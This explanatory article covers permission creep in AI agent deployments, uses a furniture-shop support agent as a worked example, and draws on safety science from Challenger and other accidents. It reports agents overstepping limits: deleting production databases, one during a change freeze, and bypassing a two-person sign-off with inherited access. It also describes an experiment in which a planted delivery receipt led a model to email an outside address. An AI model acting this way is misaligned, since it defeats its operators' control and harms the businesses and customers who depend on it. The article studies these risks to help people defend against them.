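# Permission creep and normalization of deviance in long-running AI agent deployments

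## What are permission creep and the normalization of deviance?

Permission creep is the growth of an AI agent's authority through small grants that nobody assesses together. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on files, accounts or other systems. Companies often give an agent narrow access at first and add more after some weeks without problems. The normalization of deviance, an older idea from the sociology of accidents, occurs when a group comes to accept a departure from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed. The two can reinforce each other, since a team that has seen no problems may both give the agent more access and check less closely how it uses that access. How often this happens is an open question, and some of the expansion may simply reflect what people have learned from experience.

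### Six months with a support agent

In an invented example, an online furniture shop launches a customer-support agent in January. The agent can read support tickets and draft replies, and a member of staff sends them. A security reviewer writes a two-page risk assessment. The worst outcome she can think of is that a tired employee sends a wrong draft, so she correctly rates the deployment low-risk.

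By March the drafts are good, and the support manager lets the agent issue refunds of up to $40 if a person clicks to approve each one. The staff approve almost all of them, so in April the manager removes the approval step. Many of the remaining tickets concern a new address or a lost email account, so in May the agent gets permission to edit customer accounts. In June it gets a connection to the back office, where it can start workflows that reroute deliveries, cancel orders and close accounts.

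Each decision took about ten minutes and had a decent reason. But the back office accepts a rerouting request only from the email address on the account, and since May the agent has been able to change that address. Someone who writes a persuasive enough ticket could now have another customer's sofa sent to his own flat. An ordinary misreading of the returns policy could now cancel a few hundred orders overnight, when in January it would have produced a few hundred bad drafts. The only assessment on file is still the one from January, which gave a rating of "low".

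The central claim about permission creep is that the stakes of a deployment, meaning the size and reversibility of the harm the agent could cause with its present authority, can rise while the risk assessment stays as it was at launch. Expanding the agent's authority isn't necessarily a mistake, and the shop may have been right each time it did so.

Practitioners describe much the same pattern in real deployments. Microsoft's guidance on agent identities gives the example of a team that starts an agent on a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. The job then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, which requires write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended. Microsoft writes that the "scope creep is quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited," but doesn't say how often this happens.

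The Australian Signals Directorate describes a less obvious version in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance it wrote with five cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The procurement agent's own access stays the same, but more systems depend on it, so a launch assessment can go out of date.

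### Where an agent's power to act comes from

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as a request to run a tool, such as a function that fetches a ticket or one that posts a refund. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. An agent can issue a refund only if it has a refund tool or a general-purpose tool that can do the same job.

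To reach another system, a tool needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies an account. The credential's scope sets the operations it allows and the data it covers. This scope can be much wider than the purpose for which the credential was issued, and the tool can do anything the scope allows. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a coding agent that was doing routine work on a test system at a company called PocketOS. The agent used a token issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed destructive operations on the live system. The agent deleted the production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

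Some agents have their own accounts, while others act under a person's account and inherit that person's permissions. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025 when it was assigned to fix a bug, bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes normally needed, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent had acquired the engineer's place in a safety procedure as well as the engineer's permissions, and a list of permissions would not have made that obvious.

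An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran commands or modified files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A prompt can also include an option to skip later prompts, such as the "Yes, don't ask again" answer listed in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. An auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking a person about each action. One such setting, auto mode, is now the default on Claude Code's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code has several modes between reviewing everything and bypassing prompts altogether, but rules that forbid an action outright apply in all of them.

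Written instructions to the agent, unlike these controls, influence what it tries to do but don't restrict what it can do. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt don't change what the software allows. If the furniture shop's manager types "never refund more than $40" into the agent's instructions, the agent could still issue a larger refund unless the payment system caps the amount. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues conclude from this case that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions.

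An agent's authority is everything it can bring about, given its permissions (the technical grants that let it read, change or trigger something), the credentials it inherits and the approvals it no longer needs. These have to be assessed together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but the combination allows actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

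### Least privilege and the older problem of accumulated access

Computer security has had a rule for this since at least the early 1970s. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a memo about an early shared operating system, Saltzer (1973) wrote that every program should have "the least privilege necessary to get its job done", and credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency. Because the rule applied to programs from the start, it covers agents without modification. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards body, also covers "processes acting on behalf of users".

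Organisations have trouble keeping to the rule as jobs change. TechTarget's *privilege creep* article describes the usual pattern among employees. Someone moves to a new role, receives the access it requires, and keeps the old access for a transition period, after which nobody removes it. Service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, also accumulate access. NHIMG's *Privilege Creep*, an entry on a trade site for machine identities, attributes this to troubleshooting and repeated change requests after deployment. The standard remedy is periodic review. Under NIST's *Review of User Privileges* control, organisations check whether each privilege is still needed, and remove or reassign it if not.

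Withdrawing permissions or letting them expire is more necessary when agents run for months. An agent that starts afresh with each task avoids permission creep because its permissions reset. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them dynamically or letting them expire.

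Some recorded incidents involve access that continued after the reason for it had ended. Wang and colleagues assigned 44 of their 695 incidents to a category called overextension of delegated authority, in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose extend into broader activities. In one incident, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after the owners had made them private or deleted them. Nobody had given Copilot any new access. The 44 cases come from public repositories of reported incidents, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

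Least privilege would not have exposed the problem at the furniture shop, though, because the rule compares an agent's access with its task, and the task grew too. By June the agent's job included editing accounts and rerouting deliveries, so it needed those permissions, and an auditor who applied the rule every month could have approved its access each time. Privilege creep in IT usually means access beyond what the job requires. Permission creep also covers access that the job does require, if the job and the access grew together in small steps and nobody reassessed the total.

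*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege creep more narrowly, as an agent still being able to use a permission after the last step that justified it. An advantage of this definition is that creep can be counted by adding up, over all the steps of a task, the permissions that the agent could use but the step does not require. In the paper's example, a task has three steps: read, configure, and send a message. An agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two unneeded permissions at every step, for a total of six. An agent that receives each permission when it first needs it and never gives one back has zero unneeded permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three.

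Both agents have the same number of leftovers from finished steps, one at the second step and two at the third. The first agent's extra three come from receiving permissions early. Granting access only on demand would therefore remove half of the first agent's excess in this example, but it would not reduce the creep, because only revocation can do that.

### More access, more use, less checking

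People who say that an agent "does more now" may mean any of several things, and the right response depends on which one they mean.

The shop's decision in May to let the agent edit accounts is a clear example of added permissions. The access list gets longer and the agent's authority grows that day, even if the agent edits no accounts that month.

Now suppose the shop holds a sale in June and the agent goes from 60 refunds a day to 900. Its permissions are the same, so it can do nothing during the sale that it could not have done before. It has fifteen times as many chances to make an error, which is a good reason to check the error rate, but the potential harm that the reviewer would have had to assess was there before the sale. Anyone who judged the agent by its activity log would get the date of the change wrong and would also miss unused permissions.

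A small experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a reason to take unused permissions seriously. They had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, carry out a simulated mail task: read, draft, send one approved message, archive. After sending the approved message, the model received a planted delivery receipt requesting a second message to an outside address. It sent the second message in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where the permission expired when the step ended. The experiment tested only one workflow and one weak model, and the expiring permissions relied on perfect advance knowledge of what each step needed, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a scheme would work in a real company. It does illustrate why Yu and colleagues record the authority an agent can reach separately from the authority it exercises, since without the planted request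 the logs of the two kinds of run would look identical.

Of the changes that expand an agent's authority, a reduction in human checking is the one an access list is most likely to miss. When the shop's manager switched off the approval click in April, the agent's tools, credential and $40 limit stayed the same, but its authority grew because it could now do alone what had previously required a person's approval. Turning on auto-approve is therefore a grant and should be recorded with the others.

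In a less clear-cut version, the permission prompt stays on but people stop reading it. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and reports in its auto mode announcement that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though a high rate would also be expected if most requests are harmless. No one has changed a setting or made a decision, so the agent's formal authority is the same as before.

### How the normalization of deviance differs

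The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a known flaw. It occurs when a group repeatedly departs from its own standard without disaster, until the departure becomes the ordinary way of working. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* explains that each skipped check makes the next one easier to skip, because it was fine last time. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture among the causes. The people involved need not be careless or dishonest, or even break a rule. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations she had set out to study were consistent with NASA's rules.

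Permission creep is a change in access, while the normalization of deviance is a change in what people regard as acceptable. An investigator could find permission creep from a complete record of settings and credentials. To find the normalization of deviance, they would have to ask the staff what they think the rule is and compare their answers with earlier ones.

Permission creep and normalization of deviance can each happen without the other. Suppose the shop requires a manager's signature for every new permission, and the manager reads each request carefully before signing. The agent's authority still grows, because nobody is required to add up the permissions, yet everyone has followed the rules. Now suppose the agent's access stays fixed from March onward, and the shop's rule is that staff read each refund request before approving it. In a busy week they approve a batch unread, and no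 customer complains. By summer, new employees learn to approve batches unread as the normal procedure and find the old rule fussy.

Permission creep and the normalization of deviance are most worrying when they occur together. Suppose the shop's policy requires a security review before the agent gains any new power to change records, and the team skips the review for account editing because refunds went so well. The team has then relied on the agent's clean record instead of a review to justify the new permission, and it will find skipping the review easier in June.

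An agent's authority can also grow without either process. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. This is more permissive than the joint guidance of two months earlier, which restricted agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but both have the same starting point. A shop that followed the July advice might give its agent the same powers that the invented agent had by June. The difference is that someone would have reviewed the refunds, account edits and rerouting together in a second assessment, dated June.

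## What did safety science find about drift before accidents?

Vaughan based her account of the normalization of deviance on the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had evidence of a fault in those joints in 1977, four years before the first flight. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, a joint leaked hot gas and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) published enough memos, test results and testimony for a reader to follow the decisions flight by flight.

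### Twenty-four flights with a faulty joint

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made each booster from steel segments that crews stacked. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint. A layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas away from the rings, and neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch them. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart under load, though the designers had expected them to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the bending would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

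Inspectors took the boosters apart after each flight, so NASA had a record of the damage. The table covers the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, and the nozzle joints at the bottom of each booster. Erosion means hot gas ate away part of an O-ring, and blow-by means gas got past an O-ring before it sealed.

| Flight | Date | Joint temperature (°F) | Damage to the O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|
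| STS-1 | Apr 1981 | 66 | None |
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 70 | Erosion in a field joint, 0.053 inches deep |
| STS-3 to STS-5 | 1982 | 68–80 | None found (STS-4's boosters sank) |
| STS-6 | Apr 1983 | 67 | Signs of heat in both nozzle joints |
| STS-7 to STS-9 | Jun–Nov 1983 | 70–73 | None |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 57 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 63 | Nozzle erosion; signs of heat in a field joint |
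| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 70 | Erosion in a field joint; nozzle erosion and blow-by |
| 41-G, 51-A | Oct–Nov 1984 | 67 | None |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 53 | Erosion and blow-by in two field joints; heat on a secondary ring; nozzle blow-by |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 67 | Nozzle erosion |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 75 | A nozzle primary ring never sealed; erosion of the secondary |
| 51-G, 51-F, 51-I | Jun–Aug 1985 | 70–81 | Nozzle damage on all three flights |
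| 51-J | Oct 1985 | 79 | None |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 75 | Nozzle erosion; blow-by in two field joints |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 76 | Nozzle erosion and blow-by |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 58 | Field joint erosion; nozzle erosion and blow-by |
| 51-L (Challenger) | Jan 1986 | 31 | Loss of the shuttle |

Inspectors found damage after two of the first nine flights and after 12 of the next 15. A safety check caused part of the increase. Technicians tested each seal before flight by pumping air into the joint, but at low pressure the putty alone could hold the air and hide a bad ring. Thiokol recommended a higher pressure, which solved that problem but blew holes in the putty. In flight, those holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then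 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission that they had known about this side effect.

### How the damage became acceptable

In November 1980 NASA labelled the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent, so they removed the R. The shuttle programme's rules required a backup, but NASA waived the requirement for this joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, who was involved in approving the waiver, testified that he had still assumed there would be two working seals most of the time, even though the new label meant that the backup could not be relied on. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver at headquarters, recalled the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things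 we had in the program".

Managers left the O-ring erosion on STS-2 out of the top-level review before the next flight. After 41-B, Thiokol filed a problem report. Its analysts calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with a simulated loss of 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. The design had not allowed for any erosion, but NASA relied on this margin of about five per cent to approve the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

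Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might have the same problem. It still concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". The analysis filled 18 pages at an intermediate review. At the top-level review nine days later, it was a single chart that didn't mention temperature and justified the risk partly by "redundancy", the backup that NASA had officially stopped relying on two years before.

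Then a nozzle ring on 51-B eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, although the latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on a problem that someone must resolve or explain before the next flight. He waived it six times in a row. He reasoned that a weak pressure test had let a faulty ring through and that a stronger test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too.

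In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol asked to close the O-ring erosion problem, although the repair was still being tested. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall entered the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it the launch constraint never came up in Challenger's readiness review.

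### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for launch time was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In their bench tests, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal and a ring at 75°F had lost it for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F the ring had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

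In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

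The engineers' evidence had a weakness. Flight 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware, said the blow-by on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. The managers also compared only the flights with damage, which were spread across warm and cold days. The Commission later added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Those counts match the data for field joints, the type that failed on Challenger. Nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather too.

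Thiokol's managers left the call to confer for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". When Thiokol returned to the call, it recommended launching.

Normally Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that this was reversed that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such proof had never been available. Five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight, so a claim that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Reversing the burden of proof made the decision depend on evidence the engineers could not have had, however good their reasons for worry.

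### Feynman on success as evidence

The managers relied heavily on earlier flights, reasoning that Feynman criticized in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had noted that the erosion on 51-C reached only a third of the ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. He argued that a bridge designed for three times its normal load has a safety factor of three only if the normal load does no damage, so a crack under that load means the design has already failed.

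Feynman also objected that nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others. The model that predicted erosion was a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. Surviving one flight therefore gave little reason to expect the same on the next, just as surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette does not make the second one safe. He thought accepting a known flaw could be reasonable if engineers completely understood it and could explain its limits, but not just because earlier flights had survived it.

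Feynman found a similar decline in the standards for the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's flight. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had lasted twice as long. When turbine blades began to crack, officials dropped the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had first seen cracks. They then argued that a cracked blade didn't count as a failure unless it broke, so cracks were a maintenance matter. Feynman conceded that this might be correct, but doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast the cracks grew.

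### Sincere belief or a knowing gamble

Vaughan concluded from records written before the accident that the managers believed the shuttle was safe to fly. She had begun with something like what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers saw the danger, weighed it against the schedule and risked seven lives. The Commission's view can easily lead to the same explanation. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission held that the managers either knew the joints were dangerous or should have known.

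Vaughan's alternative has three parts. The first is production pressure. The programme had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights, and over the years people at NASA came to treat keeping the schedule as part of doing the job well, so no one had to order them to cut corners. In her account, this pressure affected what counted as a good enough reason to delay, long before the argument on the night before the launch.

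The second part is precedent. Vaughan describes the same sequence before flight after flight. Engineers found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance then became the starting point for the next review. The warnings were also easy to discount. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, the cold of January 1985 seemed like a rare event, and by that summer nozzle damage was so common that it no longer stood out.

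She calls the third part structural secrecy. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as how division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who need it, without anyone deciding to hide it. Reducing 18 pages to one chart is an example. Mulloy didn't tell the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the teleconference, because he considered it a booster matter already settled at his own level. Aldrich had not heard of the six waivers either.

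The record supports structural secrecy about the effect of cold better than it supports secrecy about the flaw itself. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but also said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters therefore knew about the flaw in the joint but hadn't heard that cold might make it worse.

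Vaughan seems to be right that the managers were sincere. Losing a shuttle would have hurt them far more than a delay, and people who had no launch to defend that night also thought the joint tolerable. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. But some people at Thiokol saw the danger. Boisjoly warned in a memo of July 1985 that a failure could mean "loss of human life", and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, and testified that he had told people so, "unfortunately, not to the right people". The Commission's "should have known" is compatible with the managers' sincerity, because a manager can sincerely believe something that a plot of all 24 flights would have called into question.

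### Rasmussen's boundary

Vaughan explains how one organisation came to accept one flaw. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily practice as a point moving in a space with three edges. Beyond the first edge the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third accidents happen.

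People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers favour the variations that save money, and staff favour those that save effort. These preferences gradually move practice away from the first two edges and towards the third, even if nobody wants more risk.

The edges also differ in how easily people notice them. Financial losses show up in the accounts and exhausted staff complain, but a team moving closer to an accident may see no sign of it. Rasmussen thought that layers of protection made this worse. If an operator skips one of four checks, the other three usually catch the error, so the operator concludes that the check was unnecessary. A colleague elsewhere may be drawing the same conclusion about another check. Neither can tell how close they are to an accident, because neither can see what the other has stopped doing.

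Rasmussen therefore trusted making the boundary visible to people more than telling them to be careful. Wiig et al. apply this idea to hospitals in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*. They argue that without continuous assessment, an organisation can't tell that it is too close to the boundary until it is too late, and they propose patients and families as an extra source of warning. They note that successive inquiries into English maternity services found similar failures recurring despite warnings from families and staff.

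The model provides no way to measure how far a hospital or a rocket programme is from the edge, so it can't predict when an accident will happen. It also implies that nearly every organisation under ordinary commercial pressure is drifting, which makes it hard to refute. It is useful because it explains why a team shouldn't expect to notice the risk rising.

### What Snook and Dekker add

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, studied a case in which several groups drifted separately. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews had been flying inside the no-fly zone with a radio frequency and an identification code meant for outside it. They also routinely entered the zone before the fighters had swept it, contrary to the written plan.

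In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook calls this "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each group had adapted the rules to its own work, which caused no trouble while the groups rarely interacted. On the day they met, the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was following the written plan. Snook adds that a shortcut can be safe for the people who take it but dangerous for others who rely on the original rule. A team that reviewed only its own record would not find that danger.

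Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, argues in *Drift into Failure* (2011) that investigators look too hard for the part or person that failed. Barkett and colleagues credit him with adding time to the analysis, since in his account each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after the worn threads stripped off a nut that ran along a large screw in the plane's tail. The aircraft family's manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew over the years in approved steps, and by 1996 the airline was greasing the screw about every 2,550 hours. Each extension looked modest beside the previous interval, but few people would have approved the whole increase at once. Dekker's account suggests that people who compare today's practice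 only with last year's may never notice how far it has moved from the starting point.

### Near misses in experiments and in the literature

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of the explanation for Challenger on individuals in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students and NASA staff read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or was saved by luck after the flaw caused trouble. Participants rated the manager whose mission was saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

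In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm was forecast. Those who had heard that the rover came through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage. The experiments isolate the effect of a lucky escape on judgement, which a case study can't do. They are much weaker evidence about whether the effect builds up over years in an organisation with engineers, reviews and records.

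Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues later studied NASA's own records. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes their finding that reports of anomalies became less frequent over successive missions before the Challenger accident, and again before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Dillon and her colleagues suggest that staff had stopped regarding some anomalies as worth reporting. For example, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 missions before Columbia's last, and NASA downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item" a few months before a piece of foam broke Columbia's wing.

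Reports of anomalies can also fall because engineers fix the problems. Feynman counted roughly 16 serious failures in the space shuttle's main engines, 13 in the first half of their running time and three in the second, and he attributed many of the early ones to the usual difficulties of a new design. To distinguish repair from normalization, someone would have to check what happened to each anomaly after reports of it stopped.

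Sedlar and colleagues also reviewed how researchers have used Vaughan's idea outside the shuttle programme. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 publications and kept 33 on safety in high-risk industries, 14 of them on healthcare. The same themes recurred across industries, including production pressure, leadership, organisational culture and a lack of negative consequences. In some cases the deviation was a sensible response to a bad procedure. For instance, nurses skipped a barcode check because the scanners malfunctioned and patients needed their medication on time.

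Sedlar and colleagues' review shows that experts in many industries find the concept useful and describe it in similar terms. A different kind of study would be needed to show how common the process is or how often it leads to harm. By the reviewers' own classification, 13 of the 33 publications are conceptual articles, and many of the others are case studies or analyses of accidents and malpractice claims. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, because the usual tools don't suit work of this kind. Barkett and colleagues therefore overstate the review's findings when they cite it as consistent evidence for these dynamics in every sector it examined.

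### An automated system that gained authority

At NASA, people changed what they would accept while the joint stayed much the same, but on the Boeing 737 MAX the software itself gained power. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an existing airframe, which changed how the aircraft handled, and it added software called MCAS to compensate by pushing the nose down. According to Barkett and colleagues, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing expanded its authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. The final version could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 in the original design.

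MCAS relied on faulty sensor data in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

All of this expansion happened before the aircraft entered service, so MCAS had no record of uneventful flights to make anyone complacent. That makes the case a poor example of people learning from near misses. It is much closer to permission creep, because the combined expansion received less scrutiny than it needed. Past success with other things did play a part. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, and Barkett and colleagues argue that trust between Boeing and the US aviation regulator had come to replace independent checking. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf.

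### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Almost every case so far starts with a disaster and works backwards. Investigators who know that a joint failed will search the files for earlier decisions about it, and in a large organisation they will always find some that look bad. Nobody sets up a commission to study organisations that relaxed similar standards and had no accident. If most organisations that relax standards avoid accidents, drift may be a normal part of work and a poor indicator of danger, and some of it may be people correctly learning that a rule was too strict. Barkett and colleagues concede part of this about their own three cases, which show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

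Dillon and Tinsley's first experiment strengthens the objection. Their readers judged identical decisions more harshly when the mission failed, and accident investigators always know that the outcome was bad. The commentary site Patient Safety Solutions recommends that when someone did something wrong before an accident, hospitals ask whether that person's colleagues were doing the same thing. Often they were, but only the person who had the accident gets blamed.

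Defenders of the theory can answer that the important evidence predates the accident. Ray called the unchanged design unacceptable in 1977, and Boisjoly wrote his warning six months before the launch. Anyone who had put the approvals in order in December 1985 could have seen the permitted damage increase. Vaughan relied on such documents because the people who wrote them didn't know what would happen. Defenders can also explain why there are few known cases of drift without an accident, since organisations rarely open their files to outsiders until an accident forces them to.

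There are a few known cases of drift without a disaster. Feynman found one in the shuttle's main engines, though he was looking only because Challenger had been lost. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed a study that used observation and interviews with 28 people in the rail industry. It found that drivers had gradually changed how they read signals to keep trains moving, and that on some journeys they routinely drove under continuous cautionary signals. The researchers could see, without waiting for a collision, that these changes made drivers more likely to pass a stop signal.

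This reply shows that drift is real and that people can detect it before an accident. It doesn't give the share of drifting organisations that go on to have a serious accident. Without that number, a manager who is warned that "this is how Challenger started" can't judge how worried to be.

People can sometimes distinguish drift from learning, though, before anyone knows the outcome. Russell told the Commission how Thiokol normally closed a problem. When inspectors found a loose bolt after one flight, engineers changed the design and the procedure, checked that the change worked, and only then took the bolt off the problem list. When Russell asked to close the O-ring problem in December 1985, engineers were still working on a repair and the rings were still being damaged in flight. A reviewer who compared the two requests that month could have seen that the engineers had fixed the bolt problem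 but not the O-ring problem.

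## How does an agent's authority grow after launch?

When NASA's managers accepted more damage to the O-rings, they signed a waiver or filed a report, so the Commission could later reconstruct the sequence of decisions. Teams that run AI agents often keep no such record. Someone fixes an error by adding a permission, or connects the agent to a second mailbox, without thinking of it as a decision about risk. An agent's authority can grow in at least eight ways, and a review designed to catch one can easily miss the others.

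### Access granted to get work moving

Many grants begin with a blocked task. Suppose the furniture shop's agent tries to look up a delivery and the back office returns "permission denied". A customer is waiting, and the administrator who gets the complaint has to work out which of several settings caused the error, because the message doesn't identify it. The quickest fix is to grant broad access. The administrator then tests whether the lookup works, but has no reason to test what else the agent can now do.

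System administrators were resolving access-denied errors by granting more access than needed long before AI agents. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, studied cases from online forums and mailing lists and found that the fix granted too much access in 38.1% of them. People mostly post when they are stuck, so the share in routine work could be lower.

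*Pincer* (2026), a proposal for automating permission decisions, describes how people who use agents also grant permissions under a deadline and rarely revoke them. Microsoft warns that some teams give an agent an owner or administrator role to unblock a pilot and never narrow it after the workflow succeeds. Security reviewers may never hear of these grants because the requests reach the IT desk as fault reports, which the desk closes once the fault is fixed.

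Other teams choose a broad role, a ready-made bundle of permissions, at the outset because a narrow one takes longer to define. Someone has to list every operation the agent will need before it has done the work, and any omission will block another task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for bundling permissions by job because nobody could set up an employee's access afresh for every task.

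A broad role gives an agent excess access from the first day. It also makes later growth hard to see, because the agent's job can expand without anyone requesting access. If the shop gives its agent an "Operations" role for rerouting deliveries, and that role also includes supplier payments, the manager can later have the agent pay a supplier without requesting new access. A reviewer who checks only access requests would miss the change.

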